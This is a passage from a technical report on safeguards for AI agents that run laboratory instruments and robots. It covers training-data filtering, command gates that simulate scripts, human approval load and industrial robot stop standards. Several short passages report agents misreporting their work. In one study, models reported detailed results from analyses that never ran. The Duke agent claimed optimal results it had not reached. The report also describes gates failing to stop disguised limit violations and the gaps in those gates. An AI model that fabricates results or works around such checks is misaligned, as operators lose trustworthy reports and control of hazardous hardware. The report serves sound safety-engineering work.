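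In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest models trained on the filtered data did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

This method is poorly suited to physical hazards because an agent often needs the removed knowledge to avoid them, as with the two liquids that give off a toxic gas. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) uses the example of bleach to show that "dangerous chemical knowledge" is hard to define when the danger depends on what someone does with the chemical. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removing such knowledge can create blind spots. Their example is a model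 that no longer understands software security flaws and so fails to avoid them.

Rathi and Radford's results partly support the idea that a model can refuse a dangerous request without knowing the details. After some extra training, one type of filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. But the filtered models had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse a whole subject.

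An agent at a chemistry bench needs to make finer distinctions. It has to warm water but not acetone, and a model that refused to warm either would be useless there. The experiment used small models and a different subject, so it is only indirect evidence about chemistry. Still, some of the filtered models' answers were fluent and completely false, which suggests a further danger, since a laboratory might act on a false answer about a solvent.

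Removing knowledge after training has similar side effects. *SoSBench* (2025) found that this removal made models safer on hazardous scientific requests but might harm their performance on science-heavy work. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such losses to the vocabulary and reasoning that harmful and harmless tasks share.

Knowledge filtered out of a model's training data is also easy to put back. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The Toronto agent can search the scientific literature and the web, so filtering its model's training data would have limited effect.

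In a laboratory, it is better to withhold credentials from an agent than knowledge of chemistry. An agent can understand that an oven is hot without having the password to its power supply. Du and colleagues advise keeping such credentials inside the service that uses them, so that the agent never sees them.

### What removal costs

The most obvious drawback of removing capabilities is that the agent can do less. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that developers should judge a restriction by the legitimate requests it blocks and the burden it places on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents.

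People have to do much of the work that the agent is blocked from doing. At Duke, someone has to reload the trap when the ions escape, because the agent can't use the oven. If the ions escape at midnight, the experiment probably waits until morning. This is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping the oven out of the agent's reach, but handing some tasks back to people makes them less safe.

Withholding a task from an agent eliminates the hazard only if nobody does the task afterwards, so the installer should compare the agent with whoever would replace it. Suppose a robot spills a toxic liquid once in 500 transfers, and someone is close enough to be exposed in one spill out of 100. A careful technician spills it once in 5,000 transfers but is always close enough to be exposed. Over 5,000 transfers, the robot would average ten spills and 0.1 exposures, while the technician would average one of each.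 Replacing the robot with the technician would therefore raise exposures tenfold.

### How removed capabilities come back

People tend to loosen restrictions that get in their way. About 20 minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign's record, outside the approval process. The campaign used exactly 20 injections and the change did no harm, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it exposed a weakness. A limit on temperature or pressure could be changed in the same way if it were stored like the injection limit.

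Adding equipment can also restore a capability that was removed. The Duke agent can use any instrument that has a suitable software interface once an operator adds it to the list, so adding the oven's power supply would undo the separation. In PUDA, an updated driver can add new commands after engineers have reviewed it and restarted the instrument's service. Du and colleagues recommend giving agents high-level tools, such as one that takes an image at a chosen spot, but would keep low-level access to devices as an "escape hatch" for diagnosis and set-up. If nobody removes that access afterwards, the agent keeps every capability that the high-level tools were meant to leave out.

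Capabilities can also return when an agent combines harmless tools. In a benign example from Wang and colleagues, an agent cancelled magnetic noise that was affecting an ion, with advice from the operator. It used the control system to measure the noise's effect on the ion and a separate signal generator to produce the complex signal needed to cancel it, because neither device could do both.

Commands that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. If one command releases nitrogen to keep a sample dry and another turns off the ventilation to reduce vibration, a small room could be left without enough oxygen. The commands may come from different agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions held by different agents can combine, and proposes looking for such combinations at the design stage.

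The number of combinations grows faster than the number of commands. With n commands there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 commands make 190 pairs, and a twenty-first adds 20 more. Reviewing the new command by itself misses all 20. Engineers can't study every pair in detail, but they can start with commands that affect the same air, power supply, container or person. Du and colleagues recommend blocking forbidden combinations of instrument states in the instrument's firmware or control system. For the nitrogen, this could be a valve that opens only while the ventilation is running.

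## Checking each command before it reaches the hardware

A valve that opens only while the fan runs prevents one dangerous combination, but most instruments an agent needs can also do harm when an ordinary command contains an unsafe value. Removing the heater isn't an option in a laboratory that has to heat things. A command gate lets the agent use the heater but blocks commands that exceed safe limits.

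### The same limits in a prompt and in code

In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared writing an agent's limits into its instructions with enforcing them in software. Their agent analyses X-ray data at the Advanced Photon Source and can also move motors. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the agent should refuse, such as a request to move a motor beyond its range, and ran each one with four models against a simulated motor controller. Of the 200 trials, 15 produced a dangerous command when the rules were in a prompt of roughly 500 words, and none did when the same rules were in the software that passes commands to the motors.

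The zero was guaranteed because every scenario broke a rule that the software enforces, so it doesn't show that the rules cover every danger. The 15 failures are more informative because they came from capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, that had been given the rules. Thirteen of the 15 were moves that were too large or ended out of range, which software can catch by comparing two numbers.

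*EAA* (2026) describes another agent for X-ray instruments, with similar range checks inside its tools. A command outside the range returns an error, and the agent can correct its request. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) warns that such checks are "not equivalent to instrument safety", which also needs interlocks and a person's approval for risky operations.

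### A script's path through the Duke gate

The Duke agent writes whole programs, so the number that matters may not appear anywhere in the text. A loop could raise a voltage by a small, harmless step a hundred times. Wang and colleagues therefore check the operations that a program would carry out. The agent can connect only to the gate, and each script goes through four steps:

1. Software scans the text of the script and rejects forbidden programming commands, such as those that start other programs on the computer.
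2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the script in a sandbox, with software models in place of the instruments. It records every operation that the script would send to the hardware.
3. The gate compares each recorded operation with the limits that the operators have set for that device, such as a maximum voltage.
4. If every operation is within its limits, the gate issues an authorisation for that exact call. The authorisation works once, and it doesn't cover an altered script.

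If an operation exceeds a limit, the gate refuses the script. If the script uses a device with no recorded limits, or if the simulation is inconclusive, the gate blocks the script and refers it to a person. That person can authorise the single call or add the device to the list with suitable limits. The automatic decision doesn't use a language model.

Some calls always need a person. These include switching off the field that traps the ions, which loses all of them, and any call to an instrument that the simulator doesn't model, such as the signal generator that cancelled the magnetic noise.

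*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement used on a machine that coats mirrors. The agent's access key carries a permission level (reading, running recipes or manual control), and the control software checks that level on every command. An interlock that stops an operator at the control panel also stops the agent. This arrangement doesn't require maintaining a simulator, but it lets the agent perform any operation at its level without separate authorisation. Penkov and colleagues have not tested it against deliberate attempts to break it.

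### A request for 120 °C

Suppose the chemistry bench had a gate like Duke's, with a limit of 80 °C on the heater. A chemist asks the agent to dry a powder quickly. The agent writes a script that puts the vial on the heater and sets the heater to 120 °C for ten minutes. The text scan finds nothing forbidden. The simulator then records the 120 °C setting, and the gate compares it with the limit and blocks the script before the real heater receives any command.

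The gate returns an error that gives the device and its limit, so the agent rewrites the script for 80 °C and a longer time. The new script needs its own simulation and authorisation. It passes, and the heater warms to 80 °C.

The agent might instead have written a loop that starts at 20 °C and raises the setting by 15 °C six times. No number in that script is above 80, but the simulator would record these settings:

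35, 50, 65, 80, 95, 110 °C

The fifth setting is over the limit, so the gate blocks the whole script before the first step runs. Checking only the size of each step would have allowed the script to run.

If the chemist has a good reason to use 120 °C, someone can approve that one run or raise the limit. Approving the run is safer, because a higher limit would apply to every later script.

An authorised command may still have no effect. Penkov and colleagues found that their control software accepted one badly formed command and then discarded it without a record, so the sender treated a power supply as on when it was off. The same fault would be dangerous if the discarded command were one to switch off a heater. Penkov's team recommends reading the device's state after every command. Tripathi and colleagues found a related problem in the models, which sometimes reported detailed results from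 analyses that had never run. Their software now blocks a result unless a tool ran.

### What the agent achieved within the limits

The Duke agent could still do useful work within these limits. It built five calibration procedures, which cool the ions, find the right laser frequency, cool the ions further and measure how they respond to laser pulses. Operators began each one with a short prompt and supplied facts such as the alignment of the lasers. Four needed no further advice. For the other, the operator asked for a faster cooling sequence, and the agent shortened it from about 80 milliseconds to 19 with comparable results.

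The magnetic noise was harder to cancel. The agent extended how long an ion kept its quantum state from about 0.18 milliseconds to about 1.5, but only with repeated advice. It kept reporting that it had reached the best result when its method had only stopped improving. When the researchers later asked the model most of the same questions separately, it answered them correctly. The difficulty came from the agent's judgement and had little to do with the gate.

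The gate also approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in a test set. By the 3/n rule, its true rate of false refusals on scripts like these is probably below 0.5%. Under attack, a copy of the gate reliably stopped plain violations of its limits but not every disguised one. The gate is therefore better suited to an agent that makes mistakes than to one that tries to evade it.

### What the gate doesn't check

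Wang and colleagues designed the gate to protect hardware, and it doesn't check whether an experiment is sensible. A script that heats the vial of acetone to 80 °C would boil the solvent, but it passes because the temperature is within the heater's limit. In a less dangerous case, the agent's early recipe for the mirror machine was valid, but the spacing of the mirror's layers was 20% off target. Two rounds of measurement and correction reduced the error to 0.79%. Trial and error isn't a safe way to learn that a solvent will boil, so the gate also needs a limit for the vial's contents, which barcodes could supply.

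A script may also choose its next step based on a measurement. The simulator has to supply a value for that measurement, and if the value is always the same, the simulator follows only one path. Duke's photon counter, for example, always returns zero in simulation. On the bench, a script might read a moisture sensor and add heat if the powder is still damp. If the simulated sensor always reads dry, the extra heating never appears in the record.

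Simulating every path soon becomes impractical, because a script with k yes-or-no measurements can have up to 2ᵏ paths, or 1,024 for ten measurements and more than a million for twenty. The Duke gate instead rejects scripts when it detects that they depend on a measurement. This rules out experiments that must react within a fraction of a second, but the agent can still run one script, study the result and submit another. A limit in the heater's driver would also help, because it applies when each command is issued, whichever path the script took.

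Stored approvals are another weakness. To save time, the gate stores each script it has approved and skips the simulation if the agent submits an identical copy. These approvals don't expire, so if the laboratory lowers the heater's limit from 80 °C to 50 °C, a script approved to heat to 75 °C can still run until someone cancels its approval. Wang and colleagues leave cancellation to the operators, because simulating every script again after each change would take too long during routine tuning. Rechecking might be faster if the gate stored the recorded operations with each approval and compared them with the new limits, without running the simulator.

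The operators also have to think of the right limits. Two heaters in one enclosure can overheat it while each stays below its own maximum, unless someone has written a limit for the pair. The paper is also inconsistent about unlisted devices. The gate blocks them according to its description of the review process, but lets them through as out of scope according to its table of the gate's boundaries. Anyone who installs a similar gate should test how it handles a harmless unlisted device.

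### Simulating the laboratory as it stands

A command's safety can depend on what happened earlier. Adding a millilitre to an empty well is harmless, but the same command makes a full well overflow. Liu and colleagues in Toronto split such checks among several programs. One compares a request with the approved campaign, another confirms that the sample exists, and a third checks the state of the instrument.

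*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps a live model of a pipetting robot's workspace, including the volume in each container. Before the robot runs a block of commands, the software runs it on a copy of the model. In one experiment, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The simulator rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. The agent mixed the liquid with seven tips instead.

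This workaround caused an error that the simulator didn't model. Dye coated the insides of the seven tips and washed out during a later step, which added about 41% to a 12-microlitre transfer. The agent found the cause through further experiments. With food dye, the error only spoiled a measurement, but a similar excess of a reactive chemical could be dangerous.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, gives a mathematical form to operating boundaries. The allowed states of the laboratory form a set:

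C = { x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m }

Here x lists everything relevant, such as temperatures, pressures, positions and materials, and each cᵢ is one rule. For the heater, the rule could be c(x) = T − 80, where T is its temperature in °C. At 120 °C, c(x) is 40, which is above zero, so x is outside the boundary.

The framework treats each operation like a bank transaction. Software reserves the equipment, simulates the change, checks that every point in the simulation stays within the boundary, executes the command and confirms the result. If a step fails, the software aborts the operation and logs it. In the framework's example, an agent proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command, and the agent revises its plan to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. A limit on the heater would not have stopped the original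 command, because that command specified a quantity of catalyst.

The simulator can make that prediction only if it is given the amount of heat the reaction releases. This may be unknown for a new reaction, so under the framework, restrictions should be tight until someone has measured it. The evidence for the framework consists of worked cases and benchmarks in which models made unsafe choices. It does not yet include data on how well such a gate performs, which laboratories would collect under the framework by tracking their own incidents and false alarms.

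### Gates that interpret the request

The gate that Obi and colleagues built starts from the words of a request. A language model looks for hazards in the task itself, in the surroundings and in the circumstances of the person the robot serves. Software then matches each hazard with a template that people have written, and fixed rules decide. The gate rejects the request if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It asks a person if a hazard has no template or if important information is missing. Otherwise it authorises the request and attaches a task safety contract, which contains three kinds of condition. For the vial of acetone, they might be:

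- **Invariant:** the vial stays below 50 °C throughout the job.
- **Guard:** the fume hood is running before the heater starts.
- **Abort condition:** the job stops if a vapour sensor sounds.

Software checks the robot's plan against the contract, then checks again before and after each action. After a violation, it stops the robot and rejects all further actions.

Obi and colleagues tested the gate on 230 robot commands, most of which they had labeled safe or unsafe. They compared it with two language models working alone and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check plans against written constraints. In the table, a safe command counts as blocked if the gate rejected it or referred it to a person.

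| Gate | Unsafe commands authorised, of 100 | Safe commands blocked, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Obi and colleagues | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

The gate's main improvement over GPT-4o is its lower false alarm rate, 7% compared with 48%. The observed rate of zero for unsafe commands is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The researchers who designed the gate also assembled the test. When commands were ambiguous and the right response was to ask for clarification, the gate asked roughly 28% of the time, compared with roughly 91% for GPT-4o. In a separate test in simulated homes, the gate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, but a gate that blocked every task would have done the same.

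RoboGuard's results show how much these rates depend on the test. According to *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), RoboGuard's developers had reported that it cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. Yet it authorised 39% of the commands in the table. An installer can't assume that either figure will hold for a chemistry laboratory.

The Duke gate works only if operators wrote the right limits, and this one works only if a language model listed the hazard. A laboratory can use both if the language model can only tighten the limits. After reading a vial's label, the model could lower the maximum for that vial to 50 °C, but it could never raise it above the heater's fixed limit of 80 °C. If the model missed a hazard, the fixed limits would still apply, and a false alarm would only cause a delay.

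### Checks that continue during the job

A safety check that runs only before a command starts can't detect a person who walks up afterwards. Qin and colleagues propose "runtime governance", a software layer that checks requests against a written policy and then monitors the job until it ends. They tested it in simulation with a robot arm on a mobile base. Before execution, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, compared with 59.5% for simple fixed rules, and rejected none of the 493 legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues expect some false rejections in practice, because allowed and forbidden actions were unusually easy to tell apart in the simulation.

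During execution, the monitor detected 61.3% of violations, while the systems that only checked beforehand detected none. It detected only 24.8% of the violations in which a person came too close to the robot. The researchers chose the chance of detection for each type of environment, and those chances average 60%, so these results are little evidence of how well real sensors would work. The monitor also ignored people in every environment except the one designed for robots and people to share. People near a moving arm need the dedicated safeguards described in the next section.

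The checking software can crash. Qin and colleagues' system then halts all actions, and the Duke gate blocks scripts when its simulator is offline. This is usually the right choice, but a gate that blocks every command also blocks the command to turn off the heater. The laboratory needs a way to reach a safe state without the gate, such as a timer that cuts the heater's power.

### When a person decides

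Most of these gates send difficult cases to a person. The tools in *EAA* can require approval before any call, and those that run code do so by default. The protection this gives depends heavily on how many requests the person receives.

Suppose an agent issues 500 harmless commands a day and each gate refers them to a person as often as it did in the robot benchmark. The gate from Obi and colleagues would refer about 24 of them, GPT-4o about 240 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 400. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 24 minutes, four hours or nearly seven hours a day. If one dangerous command also arrived each day, a person reviewing GPT-4o's referrals would approve about 240 requests for every one that should be refused, and most people would soon stop reading them.

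The u × e calculation from the injury studies also applies to approval. If a chemist reads nine in ten requests and recognises 80% of the dangerous ones among them, approval stops 72% of all dangerous requests (0.9 × 0.8). If the chemist is overloaded and reads only one in ten, approval stops 8%.

These shares are invented, because researchers working on gates have hardly studied the people who approve requests. Qin and colleagues had a computer generate approvals at random, which showed that the software waits for an answer but didn't show whether people give good ones. *Safe-SDL* warns of "perfunctory approval" and of operators losing attention when they have too much to watch. It recommends hiding routine information and highlighting anomalies, which seems sensible, but it offers no data on how well this works.

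One approval can also cover many actions. At Duke, a person can authorise a call for repeated use, and the authorisation lasts across sessions until it is used up or someone revokes it. This is reasonable for a signal generator that the agent must adjust repeatedly, but nobody reviews the later calls. Du and colleagues add that an agent's memory of an approval must not replace the recorded approval. If an agent recalls that a chemist once allowed 120 °C, the gate should still check for a valid authorisation.

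Requests are easier to review carefully when they state the physical action and the facts that bear on its safety. A chemist can't judge "Run script 48?" but would easily notice the mistake in "Heat vial 3 to 80 °C; the label reads acetone, which boils at 56 °C." If the same harmless request keeps coming back, the operators can write a limit for it that the gate applies automatically, which leaves the chemist more time for requests that need expert judgment.

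## Guarding people from a moving robot

A command gate can approve a movement while the bench is clear, but a technician may walk up a second later. Engineers who install industrial robots have long dealt with this problem. Their safeguards mostly respond to where people are and how fast the robot moves, not to whether its instructions make sense. They work the same way whether the movement comes from a fixed program or a language model.

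### Fences, doors and stops

The simplest safeguard is a fence with an interlocked door, which works like the gate on the power press. Opening the door stops the arm. If the arm started again once the door was shut, it could endanger someone still inside, so robot cells also have a restart interlock, which keeps the arm still until someone presses a reset button. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* lists this interlock among the subjects of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The button should be outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole cell. An agent may have commands ready to send as soon as the controller accepts them, so the reset should be a physical button with no software equivalent that the agent could call.

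ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a guide by Matthias Umbreit, who sits on standards committees for robot safety, describes three kinds of stop in it:

- An **emergency stop** halts all hazardous functions when someone presses a button.
- A **protective stop** halts the hazardous functions that a device such as a door switch or light curtain guards against, when that device triggers it.
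- A **normal stop** ends ordinary work, for example at the end of a shift, without dropping the load. One reason for adding it was to keep people from using the emergency stop for routine shutdowns.

An agent can safely have the normal stop as one of its tools, but the protective stop has to work without the agent. Someone has to decide to use the emergency stop, and they may have little time, since an arm moving at 2 metres per second covers a metre in half a second.

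Technicians sometimes have to work inside the fence while the robot has power, for instance to teach it a position. The standard then limits the robot to 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, the 20-kilogram arm from earlier sections has about 0.6 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 40 joules at 2 metres per second. The technician may also hold an enabling switch that triggers a protective stop when released.

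### How the standard rates a stop

Stop circuits can fail too, for example when the contacts of a relay weld together. Safety standards grade a safety function by its probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves it unable to protect anyone. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) from a, the weakest, to e, and IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL). The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gives a default level for each function, and the table adds the failure rate each performance level allows.

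| Safety function | Default level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | PL c or SIL 1 | Below 3 in a million at PL c |
| Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 | Below 1 in a million |
| Enabling switch | PL d or SIL 2 | Below 1 in a million |
| Reduced speed | PL d or SIL 2 | Below 1 in a million |

A protective stop that only just meets PL d has about a 0.9% chance of failing dangerously in a year of continuous use (8,760 hours). Among 114 such robots, there would be about one failure a year. A failure would injure someone only if a person needed the stop before anyone found the fault.

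The emergency stop probably has the lower rating because it backs up the other safeguards and works only if a person presses it in time. A more reliable circuit would not help if no one pressed the stop in time.

The 2011 edition required PL d for safety functions in general, with an architecture called category 3, in which a single fault must not disable the function. Designers usually achieve this with two separate channels. The new edition largely drops that blanket rule. Designers can use the default levels or justify different ones with a more thorough risk assessment. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot-control maker KEBA, two channels are no longer compulsory if the failure rate is low enough.

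The new edition also puts very weak robots in their own class, Class I. IBF Solutions reports that these robots usually need only PL b, and ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that the standard includes a test of the maximum force they can exert. An installer who chooses a weaker arm reduces the hazard and needs simpler controls.

A safeguard can have a high rating and still leave some ways to reach the robot uncovered. A PL d light curtain across the front of a cell doesn't detect someone who comes in from the side. The ratings also fit vision models poorly. They suit switches, relays and simple programs, whose faults engineers understand well, but a vision model can fail to recognise a crouching technician even when every component works as designed.

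### Keeping a safe distance

Fences take up space and make it awkward for people to hand things to a robot. Speed-and-separation monitoring can replace the fence with sensors that measure how close people are and stop the robot before it can touch them. Its formula first appeared in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. As *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains, the new ISO 10218 moves it into an annex that installers must follow to comply, and links the method more explicitly to the reliability ratings. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula for the smallest permitted distance between a person and any hazardous moving part:

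S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table shows the calculation for a robot that takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, the times used in *Safe physical HRI*. The robot's speed of 1 metre per second, its steady braking and the sensor allowances are assumptions for this example. The person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the standard figure when the person's speed is not measured.

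| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.43) | 0.848 |
| S_r | Distance the robot moves before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.100 |
| S_s | Distance the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.43 | 0.215 |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.100 |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Assumed | 0.050 |
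| S_p | Total | | 1.313 |

The robot must begin to stop when the person is about 1.3 metres away. Nearly two-thirds of that distance is what the person walks before the robot stops, so a robot that stops in less time saves a lot of space even at the same speed.

Slowing the robot also shortens the distance, because it then needs less time to stop. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves a version of the formula for the highest robot speed allowed at a given distance S:

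v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking deceleration, T_r is its reaction time, and C now includes all the sensor allowances. For the robot in the table, which brakes at about 2.3 metres per second squared, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | Highest robot speed |
|---|---|
| 1.31 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.73 m/s |
| 0.76 m | 0.50 m/s |
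| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.31 m | 0 |

These limits are close to other researchers' calculations. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a much shorter distance, 0.236 metres, for a robot that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100. But that example combines a speed of 5 metres per second with a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. Braking steadily from that speed in 100 milliseconds would take 25 centimetres, which raises the total to about 0.44 metres before any allowance for errors in locating the person. An installer should measure the stopping distance on the real robot, at full speed and with its heaviest load.

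According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), factories usually apply the method by surrounding the robot with a light curtain and stopping it when someone crosses. Some research systems instead track people continuously and calculate everywhere they could reach in the next moment, which can let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 metres away. This makes the robot more useful, but safety then depends much more on the tracking, whereas a light curtain only has to detect a broken beam.

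After a protective stop, the motors may keep their power while the safety system checks that the robot stays still. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the American version of the standard now calls this a "monitored standstill". The robot can resume once the person has moved away. An agent's software needs to handle these pauses, because an agent that mistakes one for a fault may resend its command.

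### Letting the robot touch people gently

Some robots work so close to people that contact is likely. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. IBF Solutions reports that this approach has recently become much more important in practice. The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part against something.

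*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a limit on contact becomes a limit on speed. The method treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. All the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring, and the force at full compression must not exceed F_max:

½μv² = F_max² / 2k, so v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Here μ combines the moving masses of the robot (m_r) and the body part (m_h), with 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h. Suppose the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre, and an arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms hits a 1-kilogram hand. The combined mass is then 0.91 kilograms, and the speed limit is 0.70 metres per second. If the hand is resting against the bench and can't move away, μ is the full 10 kilograms, and the speed limit falls to 0.21 metres per second. The motors may keep pushing after the impact,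 so the controller needs a separate limit on their force.

The force limit mainly suits broad or padded surfaces. For sharp edges and tools, the standard also limits pressure, which is force divided by area. A force of 150 newtons produces 100 times as much pressure on the 1-square-millimetre tip of a pipette as it does over 1 square centimetre. At the same speed, an arm may therefore be safe with a padded gripper and dangerous with a pipette. An agent that can change its own tools could make a safe arm dangerous, so the speed limit should change automatically with the tool.

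An installer can check these limits by letting the robot strike a gauge. An annex in the new standard gives guidance on the stiffness of the gauge's spring, its padding and the worst cases to test. The gauge reading is much stronger evidence than a model's benchmark score, because the gauge measures the force a person would feel.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Engineers divide stops into categories by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. A category 0 stop is usually the safest choice for an arm on a fixed base with brakes that close when the power fails.

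A walking robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so it may fall if the power goes off. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, says current humanoid robots average 66 kilograms in weight and 163 centimetres in height. If a robot of that size collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it releases about 500 joules, more than 12 times the energy of the 20-kilogram arm at full speed. Much of the impact falls on whatever is underneath, which the report warns could be a toddler or an elderly person.

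Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* also warns that a category 0 stop removes the robot's ability to catch itself or come down under control. Its author, Nathan Bivans, is chief technology officer of a company that sells robot safety systems, so he has a commercial interest in more elaborate ones, but the physics is not in doubt. Manufacturers' instructions reflect this risk. UBTECH's *Shutdown Procedure* for a humanoid tells the user to fix the robot to a stand and lift it before pressing the emergency stop, which works for a routine shutdown but not when someone is in danger.

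Other robots keep some resistance in their joints. In Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* for a four-legged robot, the emergency button makes every joint resist movement and ignore further commands. The manual also advises allowing about a metre for safety stops on flat ground, and more on slopes.

A humanoid may have to take another step or swing an arm to stop without falling, and either movement could hit someone. Prather and Keller point out that this conflicts with a common rule in safety standards that a stop must not introduce new hazards. The stop is also much harder to rate, because whether the robot recovers its balance depends on its posture, the floor and any push it receives, and it can fail even when every part works. They argue that the rate of hardware failures per hour is a poor measure of this risk, and that engineers need tests of how often the robot recovers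 its balance. No published standard contained such tests for humanoids in 2025.

Two research groups have tried to predict whether a stop will succeed. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a neural network in simulation to judge whether a fixed stopping routine could still bring the robot to a safe position. The robot could then stop before it enters a state from which it can't stop safely. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) uses learned estimates to choose between a controlled stop and damping the joints. Both ideas seem useful, but they make the emergency stop depend on a neural network, for which engineers have no established reliability rating.

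ISO is drafting a safety standard for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft doesn't cover robots in homes or public places. For now, fences are the main protection. Peggy Johnson, who heads the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said in an interview that all humanoids have to work inside a cell that keeps people away (summarised in OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*). People outside the cell must also be beyond the reach of a falling robot, unless the fence is strong enough to hold it. A laboratory with level floors can avoid the risk of a fall by choosing a heavy wheeled base that stays upright without power.

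### A speed limit that tightens as the gap closes

A robot on a crowded bench has to reach around bottles and other instruments, so it would be useless if it stopped for every nearby object. A safety filter lets it keep moving and changes only the part of a command that would bring it too close to an object. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive when the robot is safe and reaches zero at the boundary of the safe region.

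1. Let d be the distance to an obstacle and d_min the smallest distance allowed. Define h = d − d_min. The robot is safe as long as h is not negative.
2. Limit how fast the margin may shrink by requiring dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses.
3. In the worst case the margin shrinks exactly at the limit, so that h(t) = h(0)e^(−γt). This gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it.
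4. If the obstacle stands still, dh/dt is the negative of the robot's approach speed, so the approach speed can be at most γh.

If the robot is 0.5 metres from a person, the minimum distance is 0.2 metres and γ is 2 per second, then h is 0.3 metres and the robot may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second. The speed limit falls to 0.4 metres per second at a distance of 0.4 metres, to 0.2 metres per second at 0.3 metres, and to zero at the minimum distance.

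The cap applies only to movement towards the obstacle. Suppose the agent commands a velocity of 1.0 metre per second towards a bottle and 0.4 sideways. The filter looks for the permitted velocity u closest to the commanded velocity u_cmd:

minimise |u − u_cmd|², subject to n · u ≤ γh

Here n is an arrow of length 1 that points at the bottle, so n · u is the speed towards it. If the command already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it subtracts just enough of the forward motion:

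u = u_cmd − (n · u_cmd − γh)n

The excess forward speed is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 metres per second, so the filtered command is 0.6 towards the bottle and still 0.4 sideways. Stopping would also be safe, but it would change the command by about 1.1 instead of 0.4. With several obstacles, each adds its own condition, and a standard optimisation program finds the command closest to the original that meets them all.

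If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the same calculation requires the robot to back away at 1.0 metre per second, because the gap may still close at no more than 0.6. A filter that treats the person as standing still would let the robot advance at 0.6 metres per second. The gap would then close at 2.2 metres per second, and the whole margin would be gone in about 0.14 seconds. The separation formula, which assumes that people walk, allowed only 0.23 metres per second at a distance of half a metre. A filter designed for bottles therefore can't replace separation monitoring for people.

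### AEGIS on a crowded table

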